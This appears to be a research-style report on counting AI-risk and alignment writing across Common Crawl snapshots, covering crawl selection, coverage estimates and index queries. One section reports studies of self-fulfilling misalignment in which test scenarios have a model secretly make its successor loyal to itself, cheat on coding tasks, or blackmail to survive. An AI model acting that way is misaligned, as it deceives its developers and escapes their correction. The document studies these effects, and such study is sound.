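# Growth of AI risk and alignment discussion across successive Common Crawl snapshots

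## What Common Crawl is and why people count AI-risk text in it

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that copies a large sample of the public web about once a month. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, and it has collected pages since 2008. Common Crawl says its archive holds more than 10 petabytes of data, which anyone can download for free from Amazon's servers.

For most of Common Crawl's history, its main users were researchers in various fields. That changed after 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens came from filtered Common Crawl pages. Many other developers then trained models on Common Crawl too. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, covers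 47 models released between 2019 and October 2023, at least 64% of which were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl.

Some of this text describes AI systems that deceive people, seize power or end human life. Several research groups now suspect that training on such pages affects how models behave, so it matters how much of this writing Common Crawl contains and how that amount has grown. Nobody appears to have published a year-by-year count.

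### Snapshots, captures and the URL index

Each monthly release is a snapshot, named by year and week. CC-MAIN-2026-34 is the snapshot for August 2026. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawler gathered it between 7 and 20 August and that it holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. A host is a full site name, such as forum.example.org.

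A capture is one stored fetch of one web address. The same page can have a capture in many snapshots. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses in the August snapshot were new to Common Crawl, so about two thirds of its captures were return visits. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, which draws on staff interviews from mid-2023, reports that the share was around half at that time. Adding up captures over ten years therefore counts some essays dozens of times.

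A snapshot contains only some of the pages on each domain, with more from domains that many other sites link to. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the archive covers a "very, very small" part of all existing web addresses. The archive consists almost entirely of HTML pages and rarely includes PDFs. Much of the technical research on AI risk circulates as PDFs, so snapshots often lack a paper itself but have a fair chance of including a blog post about it.

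Researchers usually start with a snapshot's index to find out what the snapshot holds. Common Crawl's *URL Index* is a table with one row per capture. The columns give the address, host and domain, fetch time, server's status code, language, and location of the stored copy in the archive. A sample query on the index's web page counts the pages from each domain ending in .mt, Malta's suffix, in a single snapshot. A researcher can count a forum's captures by replacing that condition with the forum's domain. The table for one month is about 300 gigabytes, and reading all of it cost about $1.50 in September 2025.

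Counting pages by site takes little computation because it needs only the index. The index does not contain the text of the pages, so counting by subject means processing the text, which Common Crawl supplies in separate files (5.84 tebibytes, compressed, for August 2026).

### How snapshots become training text

Developers filter snapshots before training models on them, because the raw pages include spam, menus, error messages and a lot of repeated text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open language model, gives the numbers for each filtering step.

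The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots, running to the end of 2024. They extracted the main text from each page and dropped spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies removed two thirds of these, leaving 12.8 billion. The developers then grouped near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and kept one document from each group, leaving 9.8 billion. Finally, they cut repeated boilerplate out of the remaining pages, which left 9.7 billion documents. They used classifiers to sort these by topic and score them for quality, then drew the training mix from the result. The final mix contains about 3.15 billion web documents, a little over 1% of the starting number.

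Other recipes differ in detail but show the same scale of repetition. *CuraWeb* (2026) reduced 184.9 billion documents from the snapshots of 2013 to 2024 to 41.4 billion distinct texts, so each text appeared about 4.5 times on average.

This filtering makes a finished corpus a poor source for measuring trends. When the Olmo 3 developers kept one document from a group of near-copies, they chose the one with the latest crawl date. An essay from 2015 whose page changed slightly between visits could therefore appear in the corpus as a document from 2024, and a count by crawl date would show growth that never happened. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots whose developers removed near-copies only within each snapshot. That corpus is better suited to comparison over time, although old pages still recur from one snapshot to the next.

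### What counts as AI-risk text

AI-risk text here means pages about existential risk from AI, alignment research, or the work of AI safety organisations, together with the forums where much of the discussion takes place. Anyone reporting a count should state which of these four parts it covers.

- Writing on existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. An example is *AI 2027*, an online scenario in which an AI system has the task of building its successor and looks for a way to make the successor loyal to itself.
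- Alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems act as their developers intend. In one example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models on different amounts of text about AI and compared their behaviour.
- Forum pages, mainly from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A typical page is a LessWrong thread in which readers argue over whether stories about deceptive AI belong in training data.
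- Publications of safety labs, including the safety teams of AI companies. One such page is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which the company put on its alignment research blog in March 2026.

The parts overlap because researchers often post a paper's abstract on a preprint server, a summary on a forum and an announcement on their own site, and the Alignment Forum's posts also appear on LessWrong. Counts by site and by subject will therefore give different totals, and adding them would count some work twice. A novel about a murderous computer falls outside this definition, though it might influence a model in much the same way as an essay on AI risk.

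### What the training experiments found

People count AI-risk text because of a worry called self-fulfilling misalignment. If most of the text about AI in a model's training data describes AI systems behaving badly, the model may predict bad behaviour when instructed to act as an AI assistant.

To test this, Tice and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The first model's data was the ordinary mix. For the second, the team used a keyword filter to remove most pages that discuss AI. The third model's data was the ordinary mix plus about 1% synthetic documents, written by other language models,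 in which AI systems choose to misbehave. The fourth model's data included a similar amount of synthetic text in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In the one drawn from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. Articles and podcasts supplied 2,671 of the scenarios, and the synthetic documents depicted situations like these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety. The team wrote no synthetic documents for them, so they test whether an effect reaches beyond the situations in the added documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

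| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI pages filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic misalignment text | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic aligned text | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of filtering carried over to the textbook questions, as did the much larger benefit of adding aligned text. Adding misalignment text did no harm on those questions, where the rate stayed at 40%. The direct evidence that more text about bad AI makes a model worse is therefore limited to a difference of six percentage points on questions that closely match the added documents.

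The filtering result is stronger, but it does not isolate the effect of AI-risk text. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as pages about sinister fictional machines, so the 14-point gap could come from any of that material. The team trained each version only once because of the cost, so they cannot say how much the rates would vary between identical runs.

Before release, companies train models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this with all four models. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra aligned text chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra misalignment text did somewhat better than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that such text does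 lasting damage.

OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini, far more capable than the ones Tice and colleagues used. After pretraining, it trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three copies then went through OpenAI's reasoning training but no safety training, so that any differences would come from the documents.

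On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but closer together. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five, and each did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment failures of either kind may make the subject more salient to a model, which helps it learn good behaviour later. It also says that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that midtraining may be too late for the documents to have their full effect.

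Anthropic takes the influence of web text more seriously. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, it attributed blackmail by its Claude models in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival. Anthropic presented this as a belief, and its statement includes no measurement of how much such text Claude had read. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* does report that fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved alignment on tests very different from the stories, which is consistent with the strongest result of Tice and colleagues.

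These experiments give a reason to count AI-risk text, but they vary the amount of AI text in a corpus and examine the resulting model, so they don't measure whether people are publishing more AI-risk text online. The corpus used in the main experiment couldn't show this either. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built it from Common Crawl data gathered before 2023, so it contains almost nothing written after the release of ChatGPT.

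### Dates for checking a trend

A count that rises for real reasons should respond to events in the world. Six dates are useful for this.

| Date | Event | Use as a check |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | LessWrong opens | Captures from the site should begin only after this |
| 2018 | The Alignment Forum opens | The number of sites rises, but part of the text is already on LessWrong |
| 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | More pages discuss language models, most of them without mentioning risk |
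| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | General writing about AI jumps, and loose keyword counts jump with it |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and company leaders sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Existential risk should spread from forums into news sites |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* appears | Pages that discuss it cannot be older, which exposes errors in dating |

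Some changes to how Common Crawl collects pages could raise a count even if nobody had written more about AI risk. Common Crawl replaced its crawler in 2013 and has used its present method of ranking domains since 2017. In March 2025 it raised the size at which it cuts off long pages from 1 to 5 mebibytes, so the longest pages could suddenly yield more text. *AI 2027* came out a month later, so a rise in word counts that spring could come from the higher limit or from new writing about AI risk.

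The number of captures from a site depends on how many pages exist and on coverage, the fraction of them that a snapshot picks up. If a forum doubled in size while its coverage fell by half, its count would stay the same. Coverage can change without any decision by the site's owner. Common Crawl (2026) explained in a July post that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, which include most old forum essays. Any trend in AI-risk text across snapshots may therefore reflect a change in the amount of text, in coverage, or in both.

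## How Common Crawl chooses pages, and what that does to a trend

Common Crawl has URLs for many more pages than it can fetch in a month. The rules for choosing among them determine how much of a forum or a research group's site a snapshot contains, so a change in those rules or their inputs can by itself make a count rise or fall.

### From a link to a capture

The crawler finds new pages mainly through links on pages it has already fetched. In *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, on Common Crawl's public mailing list, its engineer Sebastian Nagel (2022) listed three sources of new addresses: the previous main crawl, a small side crawl that runs just before each main crawl, and sitemaps, which are files in which a site lists its own pages. If no crawled page links to an essay and no sitemap lists it, the crawler cannot find it.

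These addresses go into an internal database called the CrawlDB, which held 25 billion of them in August 2023, according to Baack. The next snapshot, from September and October 2023, contained 3.4 billion pages by Common Crawl's count, or about one page for every seven addresses in the database. That ratio is only a rough guide to coverage. Nagel told Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, that the CrawlDB includes addresses whose host no longer exists and addresses that a site's robots.txt file tells the crawler not to fetch. It also lacks addresses that the crawler has never found or has not observed for 13 months.

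Common Crawl gives each domain a budget, the number of pages the crawler will take from it for one snapshot. The budget depends on the domain's rank by harmonic centrality, a score of how closely the rest of the web links to it. Every other domain adds 1/d to a forum's score, where d is the number of links in the shortest chain from that domain to the forum. If 100 domains link to the forum directly and another 1,000 link only to those domains, the forum scores 100 × 1 + 1,000 × ½ = 600. A link from a famous domain counts the same as any other, but it also puts every domain that links to the famous one within two steps of the forum.

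Common Crawl computes these scores from the links in its own snapshots, traditionally three at a time. Greg Lindahl, its chief technology officer, told Wilson he suspected that a link graph from a single crawl would be unstable (*Host and Domain Level Webgraph Creation Frequency*, 2023). Stability matters because the scores affect which pages the crawler fetches, and those pages supply the links for the next scores.

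A domain's budget can therefore grow as the site becomes better known. For example, Common Crawl says its crawler kept so few pages from Common Crawl's own website in 2020 because the site was much less popular then. Interest in AI risk grew after ChatGPT's release, so the sites that discuss it probably gained links and larger budgets too. Some of the extra captures from those sites would then be essays from years earlier that the crawler had never fetched.

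The link data also fluctuates. Common Crawl's graph had 5.4 billion links between domains for December 2025 to February 2026 and 2.5 billion for June to August 2026. If every site lost links in proportion, the ranking would stay about the same, but an uneven loss would shift crawl budgets from some sites to others even if none of them had published or deleted anything.

Within a domain, the crawler favours addresses that are new or not recently fetched, and a random factor gives lower-scoring pages a chance of being fetched. It also waits between requests to the same host to avoid overloading the server. In an answer about the 2017 snapshots, Sebastian Nagel said this delay usually kept a snapshot below 500,000 pages per host, a limit that affects only very large sites.

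### How an old post drops out of a snapshot

Suppose someone posted an essay about AI risk on a forum in 2012 and the crawler first fetched it in 2014. Each time the crawler returns and finds the page unchanged, it waits longer before the next visit. Nagel told Kim (2023), in *Question about the process of crawling*, that the schedule also depends on the page's score, the server's response, the file type and a random factor. After several unchanged visits, many snapshots may pass without a new capture of the essay. A search of a 2026 snapshot could miss it, although the essay is still online and Common Crawl has had a copy since 2014.

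Any given snapshot omits most archived pages. Nagel (2023) reported in a February presentation, *Common Crawl*, that the archive had captured 70 billion different addresses since 2008. One snapshot at the time held about 3 billion pages, so it left out about 95% of those addresses, though many of the pages had gone offline by then.

Common Crawl has begun testing a dataset that gives, for each host and snapshot, the number of pages fetched in that crawl and the number that the CrawlDB lists as already fetched and fresh enough to skip. For Common Crawl's own website, the second number has risen steadily and is now much larger than the first.

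The crawler treats a page as unchanged only if it is an exact duplicate of the earlier copy, so a new comment on an old forum post is enough to keep the revisit interval from growing. An updated vote count in the page's code might have the same effect. Active threads should therefore appear in more snapshots than equally old inactive ones.

The crawler also checks for different addresses that lead to the same content. It revisits one on the ordinary schedule and the others much less often. This rule usually wouldn't affect a post on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, because the two sites put the same text on pages that otherwise differ.

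A page's first capture date is a poor guide to its age. When a user asked whether a page that first appeared in the August 2017 snapshot must be new, Nagel answered that it could equally be several years old and newly discovered, and suggested looking for a date in the page itself. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (Thompson, 2024) adds the last-modified time that servers send with some pages to the index, so that researchers can study pages from many years within one snapshot.

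Growth in AI-risk text can mean growth in the stock of such pages online at a given date, or in the flow of pages newly published in a period. The number of captures in a snapshot misses much of the stock because the crawler skips unchanged pages, and it mixes the flow with pages the crawler has revisited and older pages it has only just found.

### Estimating coverage from repeated crawls

Nobody has a complete list of the web to compare a snapshot with. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then make a second catch. If a tenth of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contained about a tenth of the population. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) applies this method to the web, treating the addresses in an earlier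 crawl as the marked fish.

Pages also disappear between crawls, so the method has to distinguish pages that are gone from pages the crawler missed. The paper models the web as an urn containing N addresses. Between one crawl and the next, a fraction α (the survival rate) of the addresses remains and new addresses replace the rest, so the total stays at N. The crawler then draws a random fraction c (the coverage) of the addresses in the urn.

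An address in one crawl will be in another crawl a time Δt later if it survives, which has probability α^Δt, and if the crawler then draws it, which has probability c. The expected overlap, as a fraction of the first crawl, is

g(Δt) = c · α^Δt

The logarithm of g is a straight line when plotted against Δt, and its slope gives α. Extending the line back to Δt = 0 gives c, because two crawls at the same moment would differ only in which addresses the crawler happened to draw.

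Paris and colleagues tested the model on the German Academic Web, an archive built from roughly two crawls a year, each starting from about 150 German university sites and stopping after about 100 million records. The line closely fitted 15 crawls from 2013 to 2021 and gave a survival rate of 0.73 per year and coverage of 0.46. At that rate, half of the addresses disappear in about 2.2 years. They also fitted a separate line for each starting crawl and found that estimated coverage rose over the period. Either the crawler had become more efficient or the number of available pages had shrunk, and the overlaps alone are not enough to tell which.

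### Why one uniform urn was not enough

The simple model treats every address as equally likely to survive and to be in a crawl. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) tested this in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* with a second measurement, the discovery curve, which is the total number of different addresses seen after each successive crawl. If the simple model were right, the overlaps and the discovery curve would give the same values of α and c.

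Snapshot overlaps and the discovery curve gave different estimates for both archives studied, the German Academic Web and Common Crawl. The overlaps suggest high survival because they consist mostly of addresses that keep returning. The discovery curve depends on addresses not seen before, and it suggests lower survival and coverage.

The team's solution was to divide the urn into a core and a shell. The core is a fraction κ of all addresses. Its addresses never disappear, and every crawl includes them. The shell is everything else, with survival α and coverage c as before. The formula becomes

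g(Δt) = κ + (1 − κ) · c · α^Δt

For the German Academic Web, the fitted values are κ = 0.06, α = 0.62 and c = 0.51. The overlap after one unit of time is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.51 × 0.62, or about 36%. After two units it is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.51 × 0.62², or about 24%, and over longer periods it falls towards 6%.

The paper defines α per round of crawling, and this archive's rounds are about six months apart. But the fitted values match the earlier study only if the unit is a year, because the simple formula then gives overlaps of 34% after one year and 25% after two. The sensible reading is that about 36% of pages reappear after one year and 24% after two.

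These values show that a page's absence from a later crawl is weak evidence that it has gone offline. Of 100 shell pages in one crawl, 62 still exist a year later, by the model's estimate. The crawler captures about half of those, or 32 pages, and misses the other 30. Of the 68 pages absent from the later crawl, 30 would therefore still be online.

Every crawl includes the whole core but only part of the shell, so the core makes up a larger share of each crawl than of all available addresses. Since g is a fraction of the addresses in a crawl, its constant term, κ, should be the core's share of the crawl. On that reading, the German figure of 6% corresponds to a core of about 3% of all available addresses. This reading doesn't change the predicted overlaps.

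### What the Common Crawl estimate covers

Paris and colleagues analysed 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025, counting domains instead of pages. Under the two-part model, the overlaps and the discovery curve both gave a core of about 40% of domains (κ ≈ 0.4). Coverage of the remaining domains, the shell, was about 0.78. The two measurements gave somewhat different values for coverage, which suggests that some shell domains return more reliably than others.

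The 78% figure is for domains, so it doesn't measure what share of a typical site's pages a snapshot contains. A forum with 50,000 pages counts as one captured domain whether the snapshot contains 20,000 of those pages or only the homepage. A well-linked forum probably belongs to the core, so its domain coverage would be 100% in every snapshot, however many of its essays the crawler skipped.

The method would be harder to apply to Common Crawl's pages because the urn model assumes that capturing a page doesn't change the chance of capturing it again. Common Crawl deliberately returns less often to unchanged pages, so two successive snapshots may share fewer pages than two random draws would. An analyst who applied the formula would mistake this smaller overlap for low coverage.

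The estimate also applies only to domains the crawler can reach. A forum that starts blocking the crawler affects the model the same way as a forum that shuts down.

### Snapshot size

Common Crawl's *March/April 2023 crawl archive now available* (2023) reports 3.1 billion pages. The October snapshots of 2025 and 2026 contain 2.61 billion and 2.16 billion, a 30% drop over three and a half years. Earlier sizes also fluctuated. Thompson counts 2.96 billion captures in August 2019, 2.45 billion a year later and 3.17 billion in mid-2021. Common Crawl attributes the fluctuations to changes in the supply of URLs, the revisit schedule and operating problems.

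A topic with 31,000 captures in the March/April 2023 snapshot would have made up 10 in every million captures. If its share stayed the same, it would have 21,600 captures in October 2026, and a chart of raw counts would show a 30% decline.

Dividing by snapshot size solves this problem but may create another, because a smaller snapshot probably doesn't lose pages evenly. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would have to take more low-ranked pages and would collect more junk, which suggests that a shrinking crawl would lose low-ranked pages first. If a well-linked forum kept all its 31,000 captures while the snapshot shrank, its share would rise from 10 to 14 per million, an apparent growth of more than 40% even if it had no new posts.

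The number of addresses that are new to Common Crawl varies even more, as its release announcements show.

| Snapshot | Pages | New addresses | New addresses as a share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| March/April 2023 | 3.1 billion | 1.2 billion | 39% |
| October 2025 | 2.61 billion | 0.75 billion | 29% |
| June 2026 | 2.10 billion | 0.48 billion | 23% |
| July 2026 | 2.14 billion | 0.60 billion | 28% |

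The second row comes from Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), and the other two come from its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). If AI-risk pages made up the same fraction of new addresses in June and July 2026, the number of newly captured AI-risk pages would still have risen by a quarter.

The frequency of crawling also affects these numbers. Common Crawl released five snapshots in 2023, which added about 6.1 billion new addresses in total. The three snapshots from June to August 2026 added about 1.8 billion, a pace of roughly 7 billion a year. The average snapshot contains half as many new addresses as in 2023, but the archive is gaining them slightly faster because snapshots are more frequent.

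The number of different pages in successive snapshots also fell after early 2015, when Common Crawl stopped receiving regular donations of verified web addresses from outside. It has been able to extend the crawl on its own only since autumn 2016. A drop in AI-risk captures in 2015 or 2016 may therefore have nothing to do with how much people were writing about the subject.

### The missing suffixes of 2022 and 2023

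From 22 September 2022 to 27 October 2023, a faulty configuration in Common Crawl's list of excluded sites made its crawler skip every site under 23 suffixes. Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded* lists them. Nine were for Europe and Turkey: co.uk, org.uk, co.pt, com.de, com.pl, com.tr, co.ua, com.ua and net.ua. Another nine were for the rest of Asia and the Pacific: co.il, co.jp, co.nz, co.th, com.au, com.tw, in.th, my.id and or.kr. The other five were com.br, com.mx, co.za, cn.com and in.net.

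Common Crawl's *Errata* gives the first and last snapshots affected, and there are six in all.

| Snapshot | Crawled | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| CC-MAIN-2022-40 | September/October 2022 | About two months before ChatGPT |
| CC-MAIN-2022-49 | November/December 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November |
| CC-MAIN-2023-06 | 26 January to 9 February 2023 | About two months after ChatGPT |
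| CC-MAIN-2023-14 | 20 March to 2 April 2023 | Open letter calls for a pause in training large AI systems |
| CC-MAIN-2023-23 | 27 May to 11 June 2023 | Statement on extinction risk appears on 30 May |
| CC-MAIN-2023-40 | 21 September to 5 October 2023 | About a month before the first international AI safety summit |

The fault had little or no direct effect on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, whose addresses end in .com and .org. British universities use ac.uk, which is not on the list. The lost pages came from newspapers, companies and charities in Britain, Australia, Brazil, Japan and other countries, during the year when discussion of extinction from AI spread from specialist forums to the general press. A count of news pages about AI risk would therefore be too low for all six snapshots and then jump in the next one.

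Common Crawl's *November/December 2023 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2023) reports 3.35 billion pages in the next snapshot. That was slightly fewer than in the previous one, but the number of domains rose from 34 million to 37.7 million and the number of new addresses from 1.2 billion to 1.4 billion. The return of the missing suffixes probably explains much of the increase.

Some sites may have taken longer to recover because the crawler had to rediscover many of their pages. The exclusion lasted just over 13 months, and the CrawlDB drops addresses that the crawler has not observed for 13 months. Sites outside the 23 suffixes may also have taken some of the missing sites' places, which would slightly inflate their own captures during the exclusion. Leaving the 23 suffixes out of every snapshot removes the jump, but also removes much of the British and Australian press from the count.

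Other faults affect particular queries. In the index for the snapshots from CC-MAIN-2015-06 to CC-MAIN-2015-11, every page has a status code of −1, so a query limited to successful fetches returns nothing. The index has no language column before CC-MAIN-2018-39. Until late 2016, an error in the text extraction software garbled pages that did not use UTF-8, the standard character encoding on the web, so searches for exact phrases in the older text files will miss some of those pages.

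### Long pages and PDFs

Common Crawl cuts off very long files because some addresses lead to endless streams, such as internet radio. It raised the length limit in March 2025, but this did not affect counts of captures, because a page that had been cut short still counted as one capture.

The release figures suggest the change also added little text to the average page. For May/June 2023, Common Crawl reports 390 tebibytes of uncompressed content (about 140 kilobytes per page) and 8.69 tebibytes of compressed extracted text (about 3.1 kilobytes per page). By October 2025, the content had grown to about 200 kilobytes per page, but the text was still about 3.1 kilobytes. Any effect on AI-risk text would come from unusually long pages, such as a book-length scenario on a single page or a forum thread with thousands of comments.

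PDFs are a more serious gap. In the August 2019 snapshot, Thompson found 3.88 million captures, 0.13% of the total, that both the server and an automatic check identified as PDFs. Common Crawl's extracted-text files include only HTML pages, so searching them misses even the PDFs that the crawler fetched.

Common Crawl used to cut files off at 1 mebibyte, which made the problem worse. A PDF stores the index of its contents at the end of the file, so software often cannot open a truncated copy. Since Common Crawl raised the limit to 5 mebibytes in March 2025, PDFs up to that size should be stored whole.

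AI companies publish many of their safety reports on new models as PDFs. A count based on extracted text leaves out these PDFs and includes, at most, the web pages that link to them. If a lab switches to publishing its reports as web pages, its measured output will rise even if it writes no more than before.

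## Counting pages from forums and safety organisations

The easiest way to look for a trend is to choose a site that publishes AI-risk text and count its pages in each snapshot, using only the index. However, a page's address identifies its publisher but often gives little indication of its subject. For example, a page count gives equal weight to the LessWrong posts "A very crude deception eval is already passed" and "What are objects that have made your life better?", both of which appear in *lesswrong 260509*, a Hugging Face user's archive of the site from May 2026.

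### Looking up lesswrong.com

The URL index comes in two forms. The table with one row per capture suits large queries, while a sorted list, whose format Common Crawl explains in *CDXJ Index*, is easier to use for a single site. Each snapshot has its own list, so an analyst has to repeat the lookup for every snapshot. On Common Crawl's public *Index Server* web page, a user picks a snapshot, types in an address and gets the matching rows.

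The list is sorted alphabetically by a key made from each address. The procedure Thompson describes deletes the http or https at the start, changes capitals to lower case and removes a leading "www." It then reverses the parts of the host name, puts commas between them and adds a closing bracket. Finally, it removes any slash at the end of the address. Keys for LessWrong's posts therefore begin with `com,lesswrong)/posts/`.

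Because of the reversal, all of a site's pages sit together in the list. Software can find a page among the more than 3 billion rows with about 33 comparisons, and it has to decompress only one block of 3,000 rows.

Nagel explained to Alex (2018) that every search on the server matches keys that begin with a given string. A search for `com,lesswrong)/` returns pages from both www.lesswrong.com and lesswrong.com. Adding `posts/` to the end of the search string excludes user profiles, tag pages and the home page.

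The next step is to keep only successful fetches. Thompson counted 4,089 million rows in the index for the September/October 2023 snapshot. Of these, 553 million were redirects, errors and other unsuccessful requests, and 90 million were robots.txt files, so about 16% of the rows were not pages.

The server's status code separates most of these from real pages. A code of 200 means success, 301 means the page has moved, and 404 means the server could not find it. pywb's *CDXJ Server API*, the manual for the index server's software, describes how to filter on this field. Skeptric's *Searching 100 Billion Webpages Pages With Capture Index* uses such a filter to keep only pages with status 200 from February to June 2020. A robots.txt file can also have status 200, so a count of the whole site needs to exclude it separately.

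The last step is to remove repeats. In an example from Common Crawl's documentation, a search of the October 2025 snapshot for the "get started" page on Common Crawl's own website returns two successful captures, one from www.commoncrawl.org on 14 October and one from commoncrawl.org two days later. They have the same key but different digests (short codes computed from a page's contents), so counting distinct keys gives one page, while counting rows or digests gives two. Distinct keys are therefore the better starting point for counting LessWrong pages.

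The table's host column keeps the "www.", so an analyst has to treat www.lesswrong.com and lesswrong.com as separate hosts. Nagel told Devgan (2025) that the table makes it easy to select a host or group results by registered domain. Grouping by domain combines the two names.

The Host Index is quicker still. Common Crawl's *Introducing the Host Index* (2025) announced it as a public test. It has one row per host per snapshot, with the number of successful fetches, redirects, missing pages and pages unchanged since the last visit. At launch it covered 24 snapshots at 7 gigabytes each. One query can return a forum's record across all of them. Because each row covers a whole host, the index can't separate essays from user profiles.

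A lookup that returns nothing is weak evidence that a site is missing from the archive. Common Crawl has recommended its index server to site owners for seeing exactly which of their pages it has captured. But according to metehanai, in *[FREE TOOL] Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*, the journalist Reisner found more than 1,000 domains whose pages were in the archive even though the public search reported no captures. Most belonged to publishers that had asked Common Crawl to remove their work. Nothing suggests that any AI-risk forum was among them, but an analyst who gets a zero should also search the table.

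### Three different page counts

People who ask how many pages Common Crawl has from a site may mean any of three numbers:

- The snapshot count is the number of distinct pages that the crawler successfully fetched from the site in one snapshot.
- The cumulative count is the number of distinct pages that it has captured from the site in all snapshots so far.
- The database count is the number of the site's pages that the crawler's internal database currently lists as fetched. It is available only in a test version of the Host Index.

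Adding up snapshot counts overstates the cumulative count, because most captures are repeats. *CCAligned* (2019), a project that collected translated web pages, started with 169.4 billion documents from 68 snapshots and had 29.6 billion left after removing repeated addresses.

A hypothetical forum shows how much the three numbers can differ. It has 10,000 posts at the first snapshot and gains 1,000 before each of the next two. Authors delete 200 old posts between the second and third snapshots. The crawler fetches 4,000 posts for the first snapshot, 3,000 for the second (2,000 of them for the first time) and 2,500 for the third (1,500 of them for the first time). It also finds that the 200 deleted posts, which it had captured earlier, are gone.

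| | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts online | 10,000 | 11,000 | 11,800 | +18% |
| Snapshot count | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | −38% |
| Cumulative count | 4,000 | 6,000 | 7,500 | +88% |
| Database count | 4,000 | 6,000 | 7,300 | +83% |

The number of forum pages in each snapshot falls while the forum grows, because the crawler returns less often to unchanged pages. This count is useful for checking that the crawler can still reach a site, but not for measuring the site's growth.

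The cumulative count can never fall, even if a forum deletes most of its posts. In the example it grows almost five times as fast as the forum, mainly because the crawler is still finding old posts. Once the crawler has found nearly everything, most additions will be new posts, and growth in the count becomes a reasonable measure of new writing. The LessWrong archive contains 45,933 posts. If the cumulative count for LessWrong were 44,000 in May 2026, the crawler would have nearly caught up, but if it were 15,000, further increases could mostly be old posts.

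The database count comes closest to the number of pages a site has online, because the crawler removes pages it finds to be gone. However, the count can also rise because a site has become better known and received a larger crawl budget, as Common Crawl's own website probably has. The Host Index gives this count only for a whole host, so a forum's count would include its comment and profile pages.

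Old writing can also enter a new snapshot in ways other than late discovery. *Dated Data* (2024) examined the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama, a training corpus built partly from Common Crawl, and found that over 80% were versions from before 2023, although the corpus also included a recent copy of Wikipedia itself. Some text in a 2023 snapshot dated from 2016. Fetching a current Wikipedia article returns its latest text, so the older versions probably came from copies on other sites or from pages that show past revisions. Forum posts on mirror sites could mislead an analyst in the same way.

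### Comments, cross-posts and mirrors

LessWrong has far more comments than posts. The archive contains 906,338 comments by 22,139 people, and each comment has its own URL. If the crawler fetched every post, every comment link and every commenter's profile, posts would make up less than 5% of the pages. A change in how the forum links to comments could therefore change the page count more than a year of new posts would.

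LessWrong also has separate addresses for tags and for sequences (ordered series of posts). It has added another set for AI agents, with simplified versions of posts, comments, user profiles and tags. The agent version of a post has a different key from the normal page, so the same post can count twice. Counting only keys that begin with `com,lesswrong)/posts/` removes most of these extra pages.

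That restriction makes the page count less useful for measuring the amount of text. LessWrong posts average 1,324 words and comments average 106, for totals of about 61 million and 96 million words. Comments appear on the page of the post they answer, so the page count doesn't change when a discussion grows from ten comments to 500.

A single post can also have several addresses within the forum. One post about keeping safety research away from AI models has two addresses, one with the title *Should we exclude alignment research from LLM training* and the other with *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training*. Their keys differ, so removing repeated keys leaves two pages. Tracking codes at the end of links would also create extra keys unless the crawler strips them. In one LessWrong thread, for example, a commenter linked to a post with an address ending in `?utm_source=perplexity`.

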